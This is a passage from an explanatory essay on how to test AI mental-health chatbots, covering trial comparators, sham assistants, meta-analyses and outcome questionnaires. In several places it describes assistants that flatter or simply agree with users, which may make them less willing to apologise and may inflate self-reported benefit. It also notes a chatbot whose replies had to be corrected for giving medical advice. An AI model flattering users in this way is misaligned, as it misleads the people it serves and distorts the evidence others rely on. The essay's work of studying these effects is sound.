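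The difference between arms was still substantial, with effect sizes from 0.63 to 0.90 across the three conditions and two time points, and all the differences were statistically significant. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, praised the trial for having little missing data and for the researchers' attempt to keep in equal contact with both arms.

It is hard to say how much the waiting list inflated these results. Cuijpers and colleagues found a gap of 0.32 between waiting-list and usual-care trials. If the whole gap applied here, an effect of 0.85 would shrink to about 0.53. But almost three quarters of the people in the Therabot arm were receiving no other treatment, so for many of them usual care would have been little or nothing. An untreated group with no promise of Therabot would have been a more informative comparison.

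The trial also cannot show which part of the experience helped. Therabot's users received daily prompts, sympathetic replies and a reason to hope, as well as techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Staff supervised the conversations too, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and correcting 13 inappropriate responses, some of which gave medical advice. A friendly chatbot with no therapeutic training might have helped nearly as much. Even an assistant that agreed with its users, like the one that pleased the project manager, might do better than a waiting list, because it would give them something to talk to.

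In a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network objected that the comparison group did nothing and that Therabot's developer had run the trial. Both points are fair, although psychotherapists also have an interest in how well chatbots perform. The Dartmouth centre wants future trials to compare Therabot with in-person therapy and to include an active control, a comparison group that gets something to do. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, said that the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial's design doesn't support that claim, because nobody in it received such therapy, and the people who did in other trials may have been more or less ill to begin with.

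### Pooled trials of chatbots

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many trials. Two appeared in December 2025. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomized trials of chatbots that generate their own replies, including Therabot. The average effect on problems such as depression, anxiety and stress was 0.30, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 0.59.

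An average can hide large differences between trials, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably lie. It ran from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to a very large benefit. Some of the trials tested chatbots that offered emotional support, and others tested chatbots that taught English or explained an operation to patients.

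The choice of comparator seemed to make little difference in these trials. The effect was 0.20 larger against passive comparators, such as waiting lists, than against active ones, but chance could easily explain that difference. With so few trials, the analysis could easily have missed a gap as large as the one in psychotherapy. Zhang and colleagues also counted routine care as active, along with self-help books and health education, which makes the contrast between active and passive comparators less clear.

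The chatbot's purpose mattered more. Chatbots designed mainly for company or emotional support had an estimated effect of 0.77, while those designed for specific tasks had almost none. Company may benefit people, but people who enjoy a chatbot's company may also describe themselves more cheerfully on a questionnaire. Comparing them with people on a waiting list cannot separate these two effects.

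*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies and split them by comparator. For depression, chatbots that follow fixed rules had an effect of 0.29 against a waiting list or nothing, and 0.24 against a self-help book. Only the first was statistically significant, but the estimates are close and don't suggest that chatbots have a much smaller advantage over a book. Chatbots based on large language models had a larger average effect on depression, at 0.41, but this estimate came from only three studies and its interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55.

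*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.62 (reported as −0.40 in the paper because lower scores mean fewer symptoms). The effect on anxiety was practically zero (0.03). Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because only one of the chatbots used exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear. Only two of the ten chatbots generated their own replies, and neither was Therabot, so the averages mostly describe older technology.

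When they split the trials by comparator, the effect on depression was 0.53 against a book, 0.19 against a waiting list and 0.09 against usual care. Going by the psychotherapy trials, the comparison with a waiting list should have shown the largest effect, and reading a book is unlikely to be worse for people than waiting. The three groups of trials also differed in other ways. The five that used a book were small, with 41 to 84 participants each, and four of them recruited students or other young people. One was the first trial of Woebot, an early rule-based chatbot. Using it for two weeks lowered students' depression by about 0.44 relative to information alone.

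The waiting-list figure comes from only three trials, whose results disagreed far more than chance would explain. The largest, with 487 people in Malawi, found an effect of just 0.07. The subgroup averages appear to weight trials mainly by size, which would let this one dominate, while the overall average of 0.40 gives small trials more influence. The difference in weighting would also explain why the subgroup averages for scripted and generative chatbots are only 0.25 and 0.27, even though the two groups together include all ten trials. A single trial that randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a book or a waiting list would be a much better way to learn how the comparator affects the result.

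### Allegiance, small samples and missing trials

Even with a good comparator, a trial can make a treatment look better than it is. Researchers who have spent years developing a therapy usually believe in it, an attachment psychologists call allegiance. It can affect a trial without any dishonesty. The researchers may pass their enthusiasm on to participants, take more care over their own treatment than the alternative, or look harder for errors when the results disappoint them. They may even steer promising participants into the group receiving their treatment if they can see which assignment comes next. Kraiss and colleagues found that only 39% of the app trials had clearly guarded against this.

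Jacobson's laboratory has been developing Therabot since 2019, so a second trial would carry more weight if researchers with nothing to gain ran it than if the same laboratory did. The laboratory's involvement is not evidence that the first trial's results are wrong, and developers are often the only people with both the means and the motive to run the first trial of a product.

Small samples are misleading mainly when disappointing results go unpublished. Suppose an assistant has a true effect of 0.3, and many teams test it with 20 people in each arm. A result is then statistically significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.64, which about 15% of the teams will get by luck. If only those teams publish, every published trial will show an effect more than twice the true size. With 200 people in each arm, an observed effect of 0.2 is enough for significance, and about 85% of teams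 will reach it, so the published average will be much closer to the true effect.

Researchers can also publish a trial but leave out its failures. A team that planned to measure depression and found no change might instead report an improvement in loneliness as if that had been the aim. *The Depression Conundrum and the Advantages of Uncertainty* counts both this selective reporting and the failure to publish whole trials as publication bias. Cunningham and colleagues were open about an unplanned result. They found that more people kept to safe drinking limits when they believed they had been treated (28%) than when they believed they were waiting for treatment (14%), but stated that they had added this measure after the study was complete.

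One sign of missing trials is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern for depression, but found no missing trials when they used a standard method to estimate them. Zhang and colleagues estimated that clearly positive results were about three and a half times as likely to enter their analysis as other results. Oddly, correcting for this raised their estimate of the average effect from 0.41 to 0.54, which suggests that such corrections are unreliable with so few trials. Zhang and colleagues rated none of the 14 trials as having a low risk of bias.

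Psychotherapy researchers have enough trials to estimate how much waiting-list controls, risk of bias and publication bias together inflate the measured effect. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* (Cuijpers and Karyotaki, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of 325 comparisons between psychotherapy for depression and a control group, which found an average effect of g = 0.63. The effect fell to 0.31 after the researchers removed the waiting-list trials and those with some risk of bias, and adjusted for publication bias. For cognitive behavioural therapy alone, it fell from 0.62 to 0.29.

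The final correction, for publication bias, is uncertain because nobody knows what the unpublished trials found. In *Does the use of pharmacotherapy interact with the effects of psychotherapy?* (2023), adjusting for this bias reduced an average effect of 0.71 to anywhere between 0.25 and 0.58. Cuijpers and Karyotaki still consider an effect of about 0.3 worthwhile, and note that it is similar to that of antidepressants.

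Suppose the company behind the questioning assistant announces that the assistant beat a waiting list with an effect of 0.6. The company chose the comparator, stands to earn money from the result and can decide whether to publish it. Unless it has taken steps to limit these influences, 0.6 is better read as an upper estimate than as the most likely value. The fall from 0.63 to 0.31 is an average over many trials, though, so it doesn't justify automatically halving the company's figure, and a careful trial may need no such correction.

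Unlike most therapists, a large AI company can recruit thousands of users cheaply, so it has no excuse for running a small trial. But it can also run many trials, and if it publishes only the best, a lucky result is as hard to avoid as it is when one trial tests many outcomes. If the company registered every trial publicly before starting it, outsiders could see how many results were never published.

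## Designing a sham assistant

A sham assistant looks and feels like the real one but lacks the part thought to help. A trial comparing Therabot with a sham version could show whether Therabot's techniques matter or whether any friendly chatbot would do as well.

Suppose a trial of the questioning assistant has three arms. After a month, average stress has fallen by 2 points among people with no assistant, 4 points among users of a sham and 5 points among users of the real assistant. The real assistant's benefit is 3 points compared with no assistant and 1 point compared with the sham. Someone who would otherwise have no help gains the full 3 points, but only 1 of them comes from the assistant's prompts to consider the colleague's side. The other 2 come from what it shares with the sham, such as attention, hope and a regular occasion to think about the problem.

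*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the placebo response, which is any change that follows a placebo, from the placebo effect, which is the part of that change caused by expectancy and similar mechanisms. Here the response to the sham is 4 points. People with no assistant improved by 2 points, so the placebo effect is probably no more than 2 points.

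A 1-point benefit is much harder to detect than a 3-point benefit. If the standard deviation is 6, a 3-point difference is an effect size of 0.5, and researchers need about 64 people in each arm for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A 1-point difference is an effect size of about 0.17, and they need about 570 people in each arm for the same chance.

Splitting the 5 points into 2, 2 and 1 also assumes that each part works independently of the others, which may not be true. A user might answer an uncomfortable question honestly only because she finds the assistant kind, so technique and warmth together would achieve something that neither would alone. Researchers can test this with a factorial design, giving some people a warm assistant and others a cold one, and giving half of each group the prompts.

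### What to match and what to leave out

*Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) reviews trials of software for psychiatric and neurological conditions and traces the software's effects to non-specific factors, forms of engagement such as self-monitoring, and the active component. A good sham keeps everything except the active component. It looks like the real product, takes as much time, sends the same reminders, holds people's interest equally well and gives them as much hope.

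A chatbot is particularly hard to match with a sham because its replies adapt to the user and seem empathic. Druart and colleagues warn that researchers often compare engaging chatbots with something much duller, such as a little educational material. The chatbot may then get better results even if its technique is useless. The opposite mistake is to leave some of the active component in the sham, which can make a useful product look ineffective.

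Bos and colleagues describe a trial that avoided both mistakes fairly well. It tested a phone-based exercise meant to reduce anxiety by training attention away from threats. A threatening word and a neutral word appeared, and then a letter replaced the neutral one. In the sham, the letter replaced either word at random, and everything else was the same. Anxiety fell about equally with both versions, and both did better than a waiting list. The researchers might have credited the attention training if they had left out the sham, or concluded that the exercise was useless if they had left out the waiting list. With only 82 participants, though, the trial could have missed a modest difference between the two versions.

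How much people used each version also affects what a result means. If the real assistant helps people more than the sham does, and people used both equally, its technique probably caused the difference. If people soon got bored with the sham, their boredom may explain the difference instead. If the real assistant does no better than a sham that people used less, its technique probably doesn't work.

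### Building and testing the sham

Researchers have to name the ingredient they are testing, then remove or replace it. Of the 68 shams that Bos and colleagues found, 48 replaced the ingredient with something neutral, such as bland pictures instead of positive ones. Six left it out. Seven replaced it with an ingredient meant for a different problem, and seven used a weaker dose, such as a brain-training game that never got harder.

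The best sham for the questioning assistant seems to be one that asks just as many questions, in the same friendly tone, about neutral matters such as how long the user and the colleague have worked together and what the project involves. Leaving out the prompts without replacing them would make the conversations shorter, and asking about the colleague's side only once might still work. The sham also shouldn't just agree with the user. If agreement makes people less willing to apologise, as Cheng and colleagues found, the real assistant would do better partly because the sham did harm.

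Ideally, the sham differs from the assistant in only one respect. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani et al., 2022) gives the example of Sleepio, an online treatment for insomnia. The sham lacked both the therapeutic content and the online community, so the trial could not show how much each contributed.

A sham built on a language model may still provide the ingredient it is meant to leave out, because developers train these models to be helpful. A model told to chat about the project may still ask how the colleague felt. Researchers therefore need to read some of the conversations, or have another model classify them, and count how often the ingredient appears in each arm.

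The next step is to pilot the sham. Bos and colleagues found 313 studies with a comparison group, of which 68 used a sham. None had first shown that the sham matched the real product in engagement and non-specific effects, although a few cited earlier research in which the sham had not helped patients. People in the sham arm improved significantly in 23 of the 32 trials that reported how they changed, and in 10 of those 23 the real product did no better. The researchers usually suggested that the sham had been too engaging or had itself been therapeutic, and only a few concluded that their product did not work. Without pilot data, it is hard to tell which explanation was right.

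Bos and colleagues finished their searches in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. In March 2026, Druart and colleagues published a plan to review the comparators in trials of chatbots based on large language models, but they had not yet begun to screen the trials.

*Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* (Gallegos, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few pilots. The KIOS app gives tailored behavioural advice to people in treatment for opioid addiction. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked for a sham version to use in a randomized trial. The researchers copied the app's login, colours, button shapes and emergency contacts, but replaced its advice with true-or-false questions about drugs and its personal reminders with generic ones. They then tested the sham for four weeks with 21 people in stable treatment.

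The sham app had to meet two conditions set in advance. Users should believe that it was a real treatment, and they should not get better. Of the 20 people interviewed, 19 said they had believed it was real. Average depression scores went from 10.7 to 11.8 on a 27-point scale, and quality of life did not change significantly. User satisfaction was still 91%, so people can be very pleased with an app that brings them no measurable improvement.

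The sham met both conditions, but the evidence is weak. By a rough calculation from the published figures, depression scores could have improved by as much as about 2 points or worsened by as much as about 4. There was no untreated group, so the sham might also have slowed a decline. Users had little reason to suspect a fake, because the researchers revealed the sham only at the end. In a trial, people who know that half of them will get a sham may judge their assistant more critically.

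Most users also said that the app would not change their drug use. They thought it was genuine but did not expect it to work. It may therefore give people less hope than the real KIOS, so researchers should measure expectancy separately. They can let people try their version for a few minutes and then ask how much they expect it to help, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the average is 7 for the assistant and 4 for the sham, the sham needs more work.

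Expectancy also depends on what participants know about the trial. Lutz and colleagues distinguish trials in which people know they may get a placebo from trials in which they think they will get one of two possible treatments. People in the second kind have less reason to look for signs that their treatment is fake, but researchers must tell them the truth afterwards.

Finally, researchers can ask participants which arm they think they are in. Suppose 70 of the 100 people with the real assistant believe they have it, and so do 65 of the 100 people with the sham. Most people in both arms guess "real", so they can hardly tell the two apart. If only 30 of the sham users thought they had the real assistant, many would have recognized the sham, and their disappointment could explain some of the difference in results. It is best to ask soon after the first conversation, since by the end of the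 trial people may guess correctly because the assistant has helped them. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 14 trials of digital treatments, about half of which used some form of sham, and none reported such a check.

### What each comparator can show

A sham is one of the 11 kinds of comparator that Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023) define in *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*. The table applies their scheme to the questioning assistant and merges some similar kinds.

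| Comparator | Example | What a difference between arms would show |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Questionnaires only | Benefit beyond natural recovery and regression to the mean |
| Minimal placebo | An app for making lists | Benefit beyond a little attention and hope |
| Active placebo | An equally engaging sham | Benefit beyond non-specific factors |
| Usual care in both arms | Workplace mediation for everyone | What the assistant adds to existing help |
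| Minimal digital treatment | An app with basic tips on conflict | Benefit beyond modest digital help |
| Dismantling design | The assistant without one of its techniques | What that technique contributes |
| Additive design | An existing assistant, with and without a new technique | What the new technique adds |
| Another digital treatment | A rival assistant | Which of the two helps more |
| Treatment without software | Sessions with a counsellor | Whether the assistant does better or worse than a counsellor |

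Dismantling and additive designs are strong tests of a single technique, but they don't show whether the whole assistant is worth using. If removing the prompts makes no difference, the rest of the assistant may still be very helpful or useless.

Goldberg and colleagues consider a comparison with an equally intensive digital treatment, or with a leading treatment of another kind, the strongest test of a whole product. That is true if the assistant does better than the other treatment. If it only does as well, perhaps both help or neither does. Lutz and colleagues point out that researchers can't conclude much from an equal result unless the other treatment has already been tested in good placebo-controlled trials.

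The labels are also open to argument. Researchers could reasonably describe the same mood-tracking app as a minimal treatment, an active placebo, a minimal placebo or no treatment at all. Goldberg and colleagues suggest choosing the label based on data, so an "active" placebo would count as minimal if people hardly use it or expect little from it.

### Personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies

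The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, has run a large trial with a comparator that resembles a sham. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about that part of life, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

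The researchers randomly assigned people to nine arms. In eight, GPT-4o discussed a personal problem and gave advice. These arms covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions, and whether the model received the user's personal details. In the ninth, GPT-4o talked about the person's hobbies or interests.

About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. In the hobby arm, 59.5% said they had followed advice from their conversation.

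The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as depression, sleep and social life, into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 lower with personal advice than with the hobby chat (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who discussed a problem therefore felt slightly worse at first than those who discussed a hobby, but there was no clear difference a few weeks later.

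The −0.09 is the difference in well-being between the personal-advice and hobby-chat arms, and the hobby chat gave people a short-lived lift. The figure alone does not show that anyone felt worse after receiving advice than before, although the paper's abstract says that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being.

An average can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety got clearly worse, using two measures: crossing a clinical threshold, and a rise of at least 2 points on a six-point scale. By either measure, about 6–8% of people in every arm got worse. The trial had no untreated arm, so it cannot show how many of them would have got worse anyway. The assistant tested was also safer than the public version, because a second model checked every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that seemed harmful. Without this filter, 22 people would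 have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

The hobby chat matched the advice arms in length, model and general style, but it also contained advice. GPT-4o offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and most people said they acted on it. Someone who joins a running club on the model's suggestion may well feel better a few weeks later. Personal advice could therefore have helped people and still have done no better than the hobby chat.

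In both kinds of arm, people who followed the advice had gained more in well-being by the follow-up than people who did not. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because the researchers could not assign people to follow it. People already determined to change something may have been more likely both to take advice and to improve. People who followed the advice also rated it about one point more helpful on a five-point scale, whether it concerned a problem or a hobby.

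The comparisons among the eight advice arms are easier to interpret because each involves a single change to the assistant. When GPT-4o had people's personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher (by 0.05) among people whose details it had, though no better than in the hobby arm.

The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve" well-being. The trial supports a narrower conclusion, that one conversation about a problem did no more for general well-being than one about a hobby. The trial had no arm without a conversation, so it can't show whether either kind helped. A single 20-minute chat may also be too little to change a score that covers everything from sleep to social life, even if it solves the person's problem.

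### A therapy chatbot compared with ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues compared people who had no chatbot conversations with users of ordinary ChatGPT and users of ChatMind, a chatbot that practises solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small steps towards a goal. The 147 participants were adults not in psychiatric treatment. Those with a chatbot were supposed to use it nine times in three weeks.

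On a 27-point scale, depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than in the group that only filled in questionnaires (effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44). Neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect on anxiety or well-being. Without the ChatGPT group, ChatMind's developers might have credited the whole improvement to solution-focused therapy.

The therapy may add something even though the gap between the chatbots was small. The effect size was 0.03 in ChatMind's favour, but the interval ran from 0.46 in its favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a very large effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either chatbot.

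ChatGPT was not a sham, either. The researchers asked people to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, about whatever was bothering them, and it may well have suggested small steps towards a goal without any special instructions. In the ChatGPT group, 62% completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format. This lower use may have hidden any advantage of ChatMind's technique.

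All participants knew which group they were in, and the questionnaire group knew they would get ChatMind after three weeks. That group was therefore much like a waiting list, so the measured advantage of both chatbots over no treatment may be too large. This problem affects the comparison between the two chatbots much less.

### When warmth may be an ingredient

Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider a placebo for psychotherapy impossible, and cite the psychologist Bruce Wampold, a leading supporter of the common-factors view, which credits the results of therapy mainly to non-specific factors. A therapist's kindness may be part of the treatment, whereas in a drug trial a doctor's kindness is part of the placebo.

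Lutz and colleagues explain that a comparator offering a warm and structured relationship already contains some of the main ingredients of therapy, so a therapy that does no better may still be very helpful. But if researchers take out the warmth, participants may realise that they are not getting a real treatment. In one trial of online therapy for irritable bowel syndrome, the researchers decided that blinding was impossible and used ordinary care as their main comparator.

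One answer is that a placebo need not be inert. Charlotte Blease, a placebo researcher quoted by Lutz and colleagues, describes placebos as "moving targets" that researchers design to mimic particular treatments, and she prefers to call them control interventions. By this reasoning, a warm sham is a fair comparison for testing whether an assistant's technique works, even if the warmth itself does people good. It would be the wrong comparison for testing whether the assistant helps people, because subtracting the sham's result would remove any benefit that comes from warmth.

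People can have faith in a technology or feel that someone is there for them when they use it, and an assistant that answers kindly encourages both. Others have argued that the problem is smaller for software because there is no human therapist, which may be true of an app that only displays exercises.

Bos and colleagues recommend trials with three arms, as in the example at the start of this section, and so do Lutz and colleagues. The 3-point difference from no treatment would include the benefit of warmth, and the 1-point difference from the sham would measure what the technique adds. This settles much of the dispute, since neither side has to accept a single figure as the true effect. But three arms cannot show how much of the sham's advantage over no treatment comes from its warmth, so researchers who want to study warmth have to vary it.

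*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese trial that came close to using a sham assistant. The trial randomly assigned 1,187 adults to online cognitive behavioural therapy with AI feedback, the same therapy without it, or a waiting list. The therapy consisted of six weekly videos and an exercise in which people wrote down upsetting thoughts and questioned them. In the AI version, an animated character responded with sympathy and gave tips on the exercise. In the other version, the character kept a neutral face and said things like "Uh-huh". The researchers told both therapy groups only that they would use "the latest technology".

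The AI feedback kept more people doing the exercise. About half of each group did it in the first week. By the sixth week, the share had fallen to around 30% without the feedback and just over 40% with it. But the feedback did not make people less depressed. On a 27-point scale, average depression after seven weeks was 7.90 with the feedback and 7.75 without it. Three months later, the scores were 7.37 and 7.17. Going by the confidence intervals, the feedback is unlikely to have reduced average depression by more than about half a point. Satisfaction was also about the same in both groups, at 21 out of 32.

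So and colleagues think empathy kept people doing the exercise, because those who received a sympathetic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of continuing. However, people received such messages only when they did the exercise, so those who got one in the first week had already shown some commitment. The trial's random comparison cannot separate the effect of sympathy from that of tips either, because the AI version included both.

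The result is evidence that adding a few kind words to an exercise does not make it work better. It is weaker evidence about warmth in general, because neither version of the therapy clearly beat the waiting list, most participants had only mild symptoms, and many did few of the exercises. The technology was also old. An ethics committee approved the trial in 2015, and the program drew its replies from a collection of earlier users' responses. A current assistant can respond to the details of a person's story, which may help more, but it can also flatter far more convincingly.

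## Choosing outcomes that measure benefit

If the researchers in the Japanese trial had counted only completed exercises, the AI feedback would have looked like a success. Even with a good sham, researchers can conclude that an assistant helped people when it didn't if they measure the wrong outcome. Flattery makes this mistake more likely because it can raise some scores without improving anyone's life.

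### What validation requires

Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking that its scores are consistent, reflect what it is meant to measure, and change when the people answering it change.

Researchers commonly test a questionnaire's consistency, or reliability, in two ways. They can give it twice, a week or two apart, to people whose condition has not changed, and correlate the scores. They can also check whether answers to the different questions rise and fall together, which a statistic called Cronbach's alpha summarises on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Poor reliability hides real effects because random error widens the spread of scores, which shrinks d. In the standard formula, the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A true effect of 0.5 would appear as about 0.46 if the reliability were 0.84, and about 0.35 if it were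 0.5.

A reliable questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing. Users might give the same answer to "How much has the assistant helped you?" every week, but actually be reporting how much they like it. To test validity, researchers compare the scores with a better but more expensive standard, such as a diagnostic interview. They also check whether the scores correlate with things they should be related to, such as days off sick.

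An outcome measure must also be sensitive to change. A questionnaire about lasting personality traits may be reliable and valid, but its scores may hardly change in a month, however much an assistant helps. A questionnaire also cannot detect improvement in people who already have the best possible score.

Researchers repeat these checks for new languages and groups, as in *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9*. Evidence from clinic patients does not show that the same questionnaire works equally well for people who have spent a month using a flattering assistant.

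### The PHQ-9 and the WHO-5

The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire on the nine symptoms that psychiatrists use to diagnose depression: loss of interest, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feeling like a failure, poor concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. People say how often each has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression.

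In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested the depression questionnaire on 6,000 patients and compared scores with interviews by mental health professionals. A score of 10 or more identified 88% of people with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of those without it. People with higher scores also took more sick days and used more health care. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* cites evidence that PHQ-9 scores respond to treatment and a correlation of 0.84 between repeated tests.

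A score of 10 or higher is not a diagnosis. If 100 out of 1,000 users have major depression, 88 of them will score 10 or higher, but so will 108 of the other 900, so most people who reach the threshold will not have the condition. This matters little when researchers compare the average scores of two groups, but a developer shouldn't count a user whose score fell from 10 to 9 as cured.

The PHQ-9 covers only symptoms of depression. The project manager might score 3 both before and after the trial, whether or not she and her colleague made up. New parents may score several points for broken sleep and tiredness alone. *Factorial validity of the Twi versions of five measures of mental health* reports that some studies find the questions measure two things, bodily symptoms and mood, so two people with the same total may have quite different problems.

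The World Health Organization's WHO-5 questionnaire measures well-being instead of illness. In the WHO (2024) edition, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm and active, have woken up rested, and have had a daily life full of things that interest them. Each of the five answers scores from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 suggests poor well-being and a need for further assessment.

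Many people score below 50 on the WHO-5 well-being index without being ill. ARK's *World Health Organization Well-Being Index (WHO-5)* (2025) reports an average score of 46.7 among young people surveyed in Northern Ireland in 2025, and 42.5 among girls. As a test for depression, the WHO-5 detects about 93% of cases, but estimates of the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as not depressed range from 64% in *Validation of the Turkish version of the Centre for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale* to 83% in *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*.

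*Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations* (Sischka, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the WHO-5 as a measure of hedonic well-being, or pleasant feelings. It leaves out skill, purpose and the state of a person's relationships. Someone who spends a month studying statistics or having difficult conversations with her brother may gain a great deal but feel less calm than before. A flattering assistant could well make people more cheerful. Lasting cheerfulness is a benefit, but the WHO-5 can't show whether the assistant also harmed their skills, sense of purpose or relationships.

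### How flattery can change the answers

Errors caused by flattery don't cancel out in a trial, because they occur mainly in one arm.

A user whose assistant has just told her she is brave and perceptive may be in a good mood for an hour and remember the past two weeks as better than they were. The hobby chat in the UK trial gave people a similar short-lived lift. Researchers can guard against this by sending the questionnaire on a day when the person has not used the assistant.

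A user may also be grateful to the assistant and reluctant to report that she is still miserable. This reluctance is probably worst when the assistant asks the questions, so it is better to send them separately and promise that the developer won't see individual answers.

Participants often guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, people who have used a new mental health chatbot for a month can guess that their depression scores are supposed to have fallen. Researchers can reduce this effect by describing the study in general terms. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) recruited students for "a study on learning" without mentioning AI. Giving the control group a convincing sham treatment helps more, because both groups then have the same reason to report an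 improvement.

A change in a person's own standard, known as response shift, is harder to detect. Suppose an assistant keeps telling an exhausted user that anyone so dedicated would be tired. She may come to see her tiredness as normal and report it on fewer days, though she sleeps no better. The shift can also go the other way if an assistant teaches her to notice her moods and she starts to report bad days she used to ignore. Researchers can check for response shift by asking participants in both arms to rate the same fictional person, such as a man who lies awake three nights a week. If participants in one arm rate him as coping well and those in the other don't, the two groups are probably using different standards for themselves as well.

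Small shifts in users' answers can produce a respectable result. If flattery leads users to answer two of the PHQ-9's nine questions one step lower, their total falls by 2 points. With a standard deviation of 5, that is an effect size of 0.4, the same as the average effect on depression in the ten chatbot trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled. An effect of 0.4 on a self-report is therefore weak evidence of benefit when participants know which arm they are in, though the match is no evidence that those chatbots worked by flattery.

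### Other sources of evidence

Only the user can say whether she feels hopeless, so a trial of emotional support will always need self-report. But many benefits have effects that other people can observe.

A trained interviewer who doesn't know the participant's arm can ask about symptoms and score the answers. The interviewer applies one standard to everyone, which reduces the problem of response shift, and may notice things a form would miss, such as slow speech. But the interviewer still depends on what the participant says. Participants can also reveal their arm by mentioning the assistant, so researchers should ask them not to, and afterwards have the interviewer guess each participant's arm.

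Friends, relatives and colleagues can report on a participant's behaviour. The project manager's colleague knows whether the two of them are speaking again, and can report this without knowing that she used an assistant. But such witnesses see only part of a person's life and may have their own grievances, and researchers need the participant's permission to contact them. The project manager's husband would not be a very independent witness if she discussed the assistant with him every evening.

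Records don't depend on users' memory or politeness. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 17% of the students with access to AI said they had used it to draft text, but their chat logs showed that 29% had. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform to argue that AI has reduced both the time students spend on maths problems and what they learn from them. That study had no random assignment, so other changes in students' habits may explain part of the result. Records can also be ambiguous. More visits to a doctor might mean a user's health has got worse, or that the assistant persuaded her to get help.

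### A blinded trial with unblinded answers

In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 285 adults in Hong Kong to ten short scripted chatbots, one a day, or to a waiting list. The paper describes the trial as "assessor-blinded" because the research team did not know who was in which group. But no assessor interviewed the participants, who knew their group and filled in every questionnaire online. Blinding the team protects the analysis from the researchers' wishful thinking, but it does not protect the participants' answers from gratitude, demand effects or response shift.

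The main outcomes were confidence in looking after oneself, intentions, self-care behaviour and knowledge of mental health. The largest difference was in intentions, with an effect size of 0.59 after ten days. One of the three questions on intentions was how likely people were to use "the web-based mental well-being intervention" in the next week. Chatbot users were about to get a week of free access, while people on the waiting list still had none. Intentions rose by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among chatbot users and fell by 0.5 among people on the waiting list, so about half of the gap came from the fall in the waiting-list group. By the last questionnaire, when neither group had access, the difference had nearly disappeared. People's answers may largely have depended on whether they could use the chatbots.

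The researchers wrote the knowledge questions themselves, basing them partly on what the chatbots taught. They asked, for example, whether people can ease distress by changing how they habitually respond to it. Chatbot users agreed with such statements slightly more after ten days (an effect of 0.27), but not at the last follow-up. This shows that they remembered the lessons for a while, but it doesn't show that the lessons helped them.

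Confidence did not differ between the groups. It would be a risky main outcome for testing a more flattering assistant, because praise alone could raise it. PHQ-9 depression scores fell by about one point with the chatbots and stayed level on the waiting list. The difference in change was statistically significant, but the groups' average scores did not differ significantly at either follow-up, and the chatbot users' scores later drifted back towards their starting level. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so the day 11 answers included a few days before chatbot use began.

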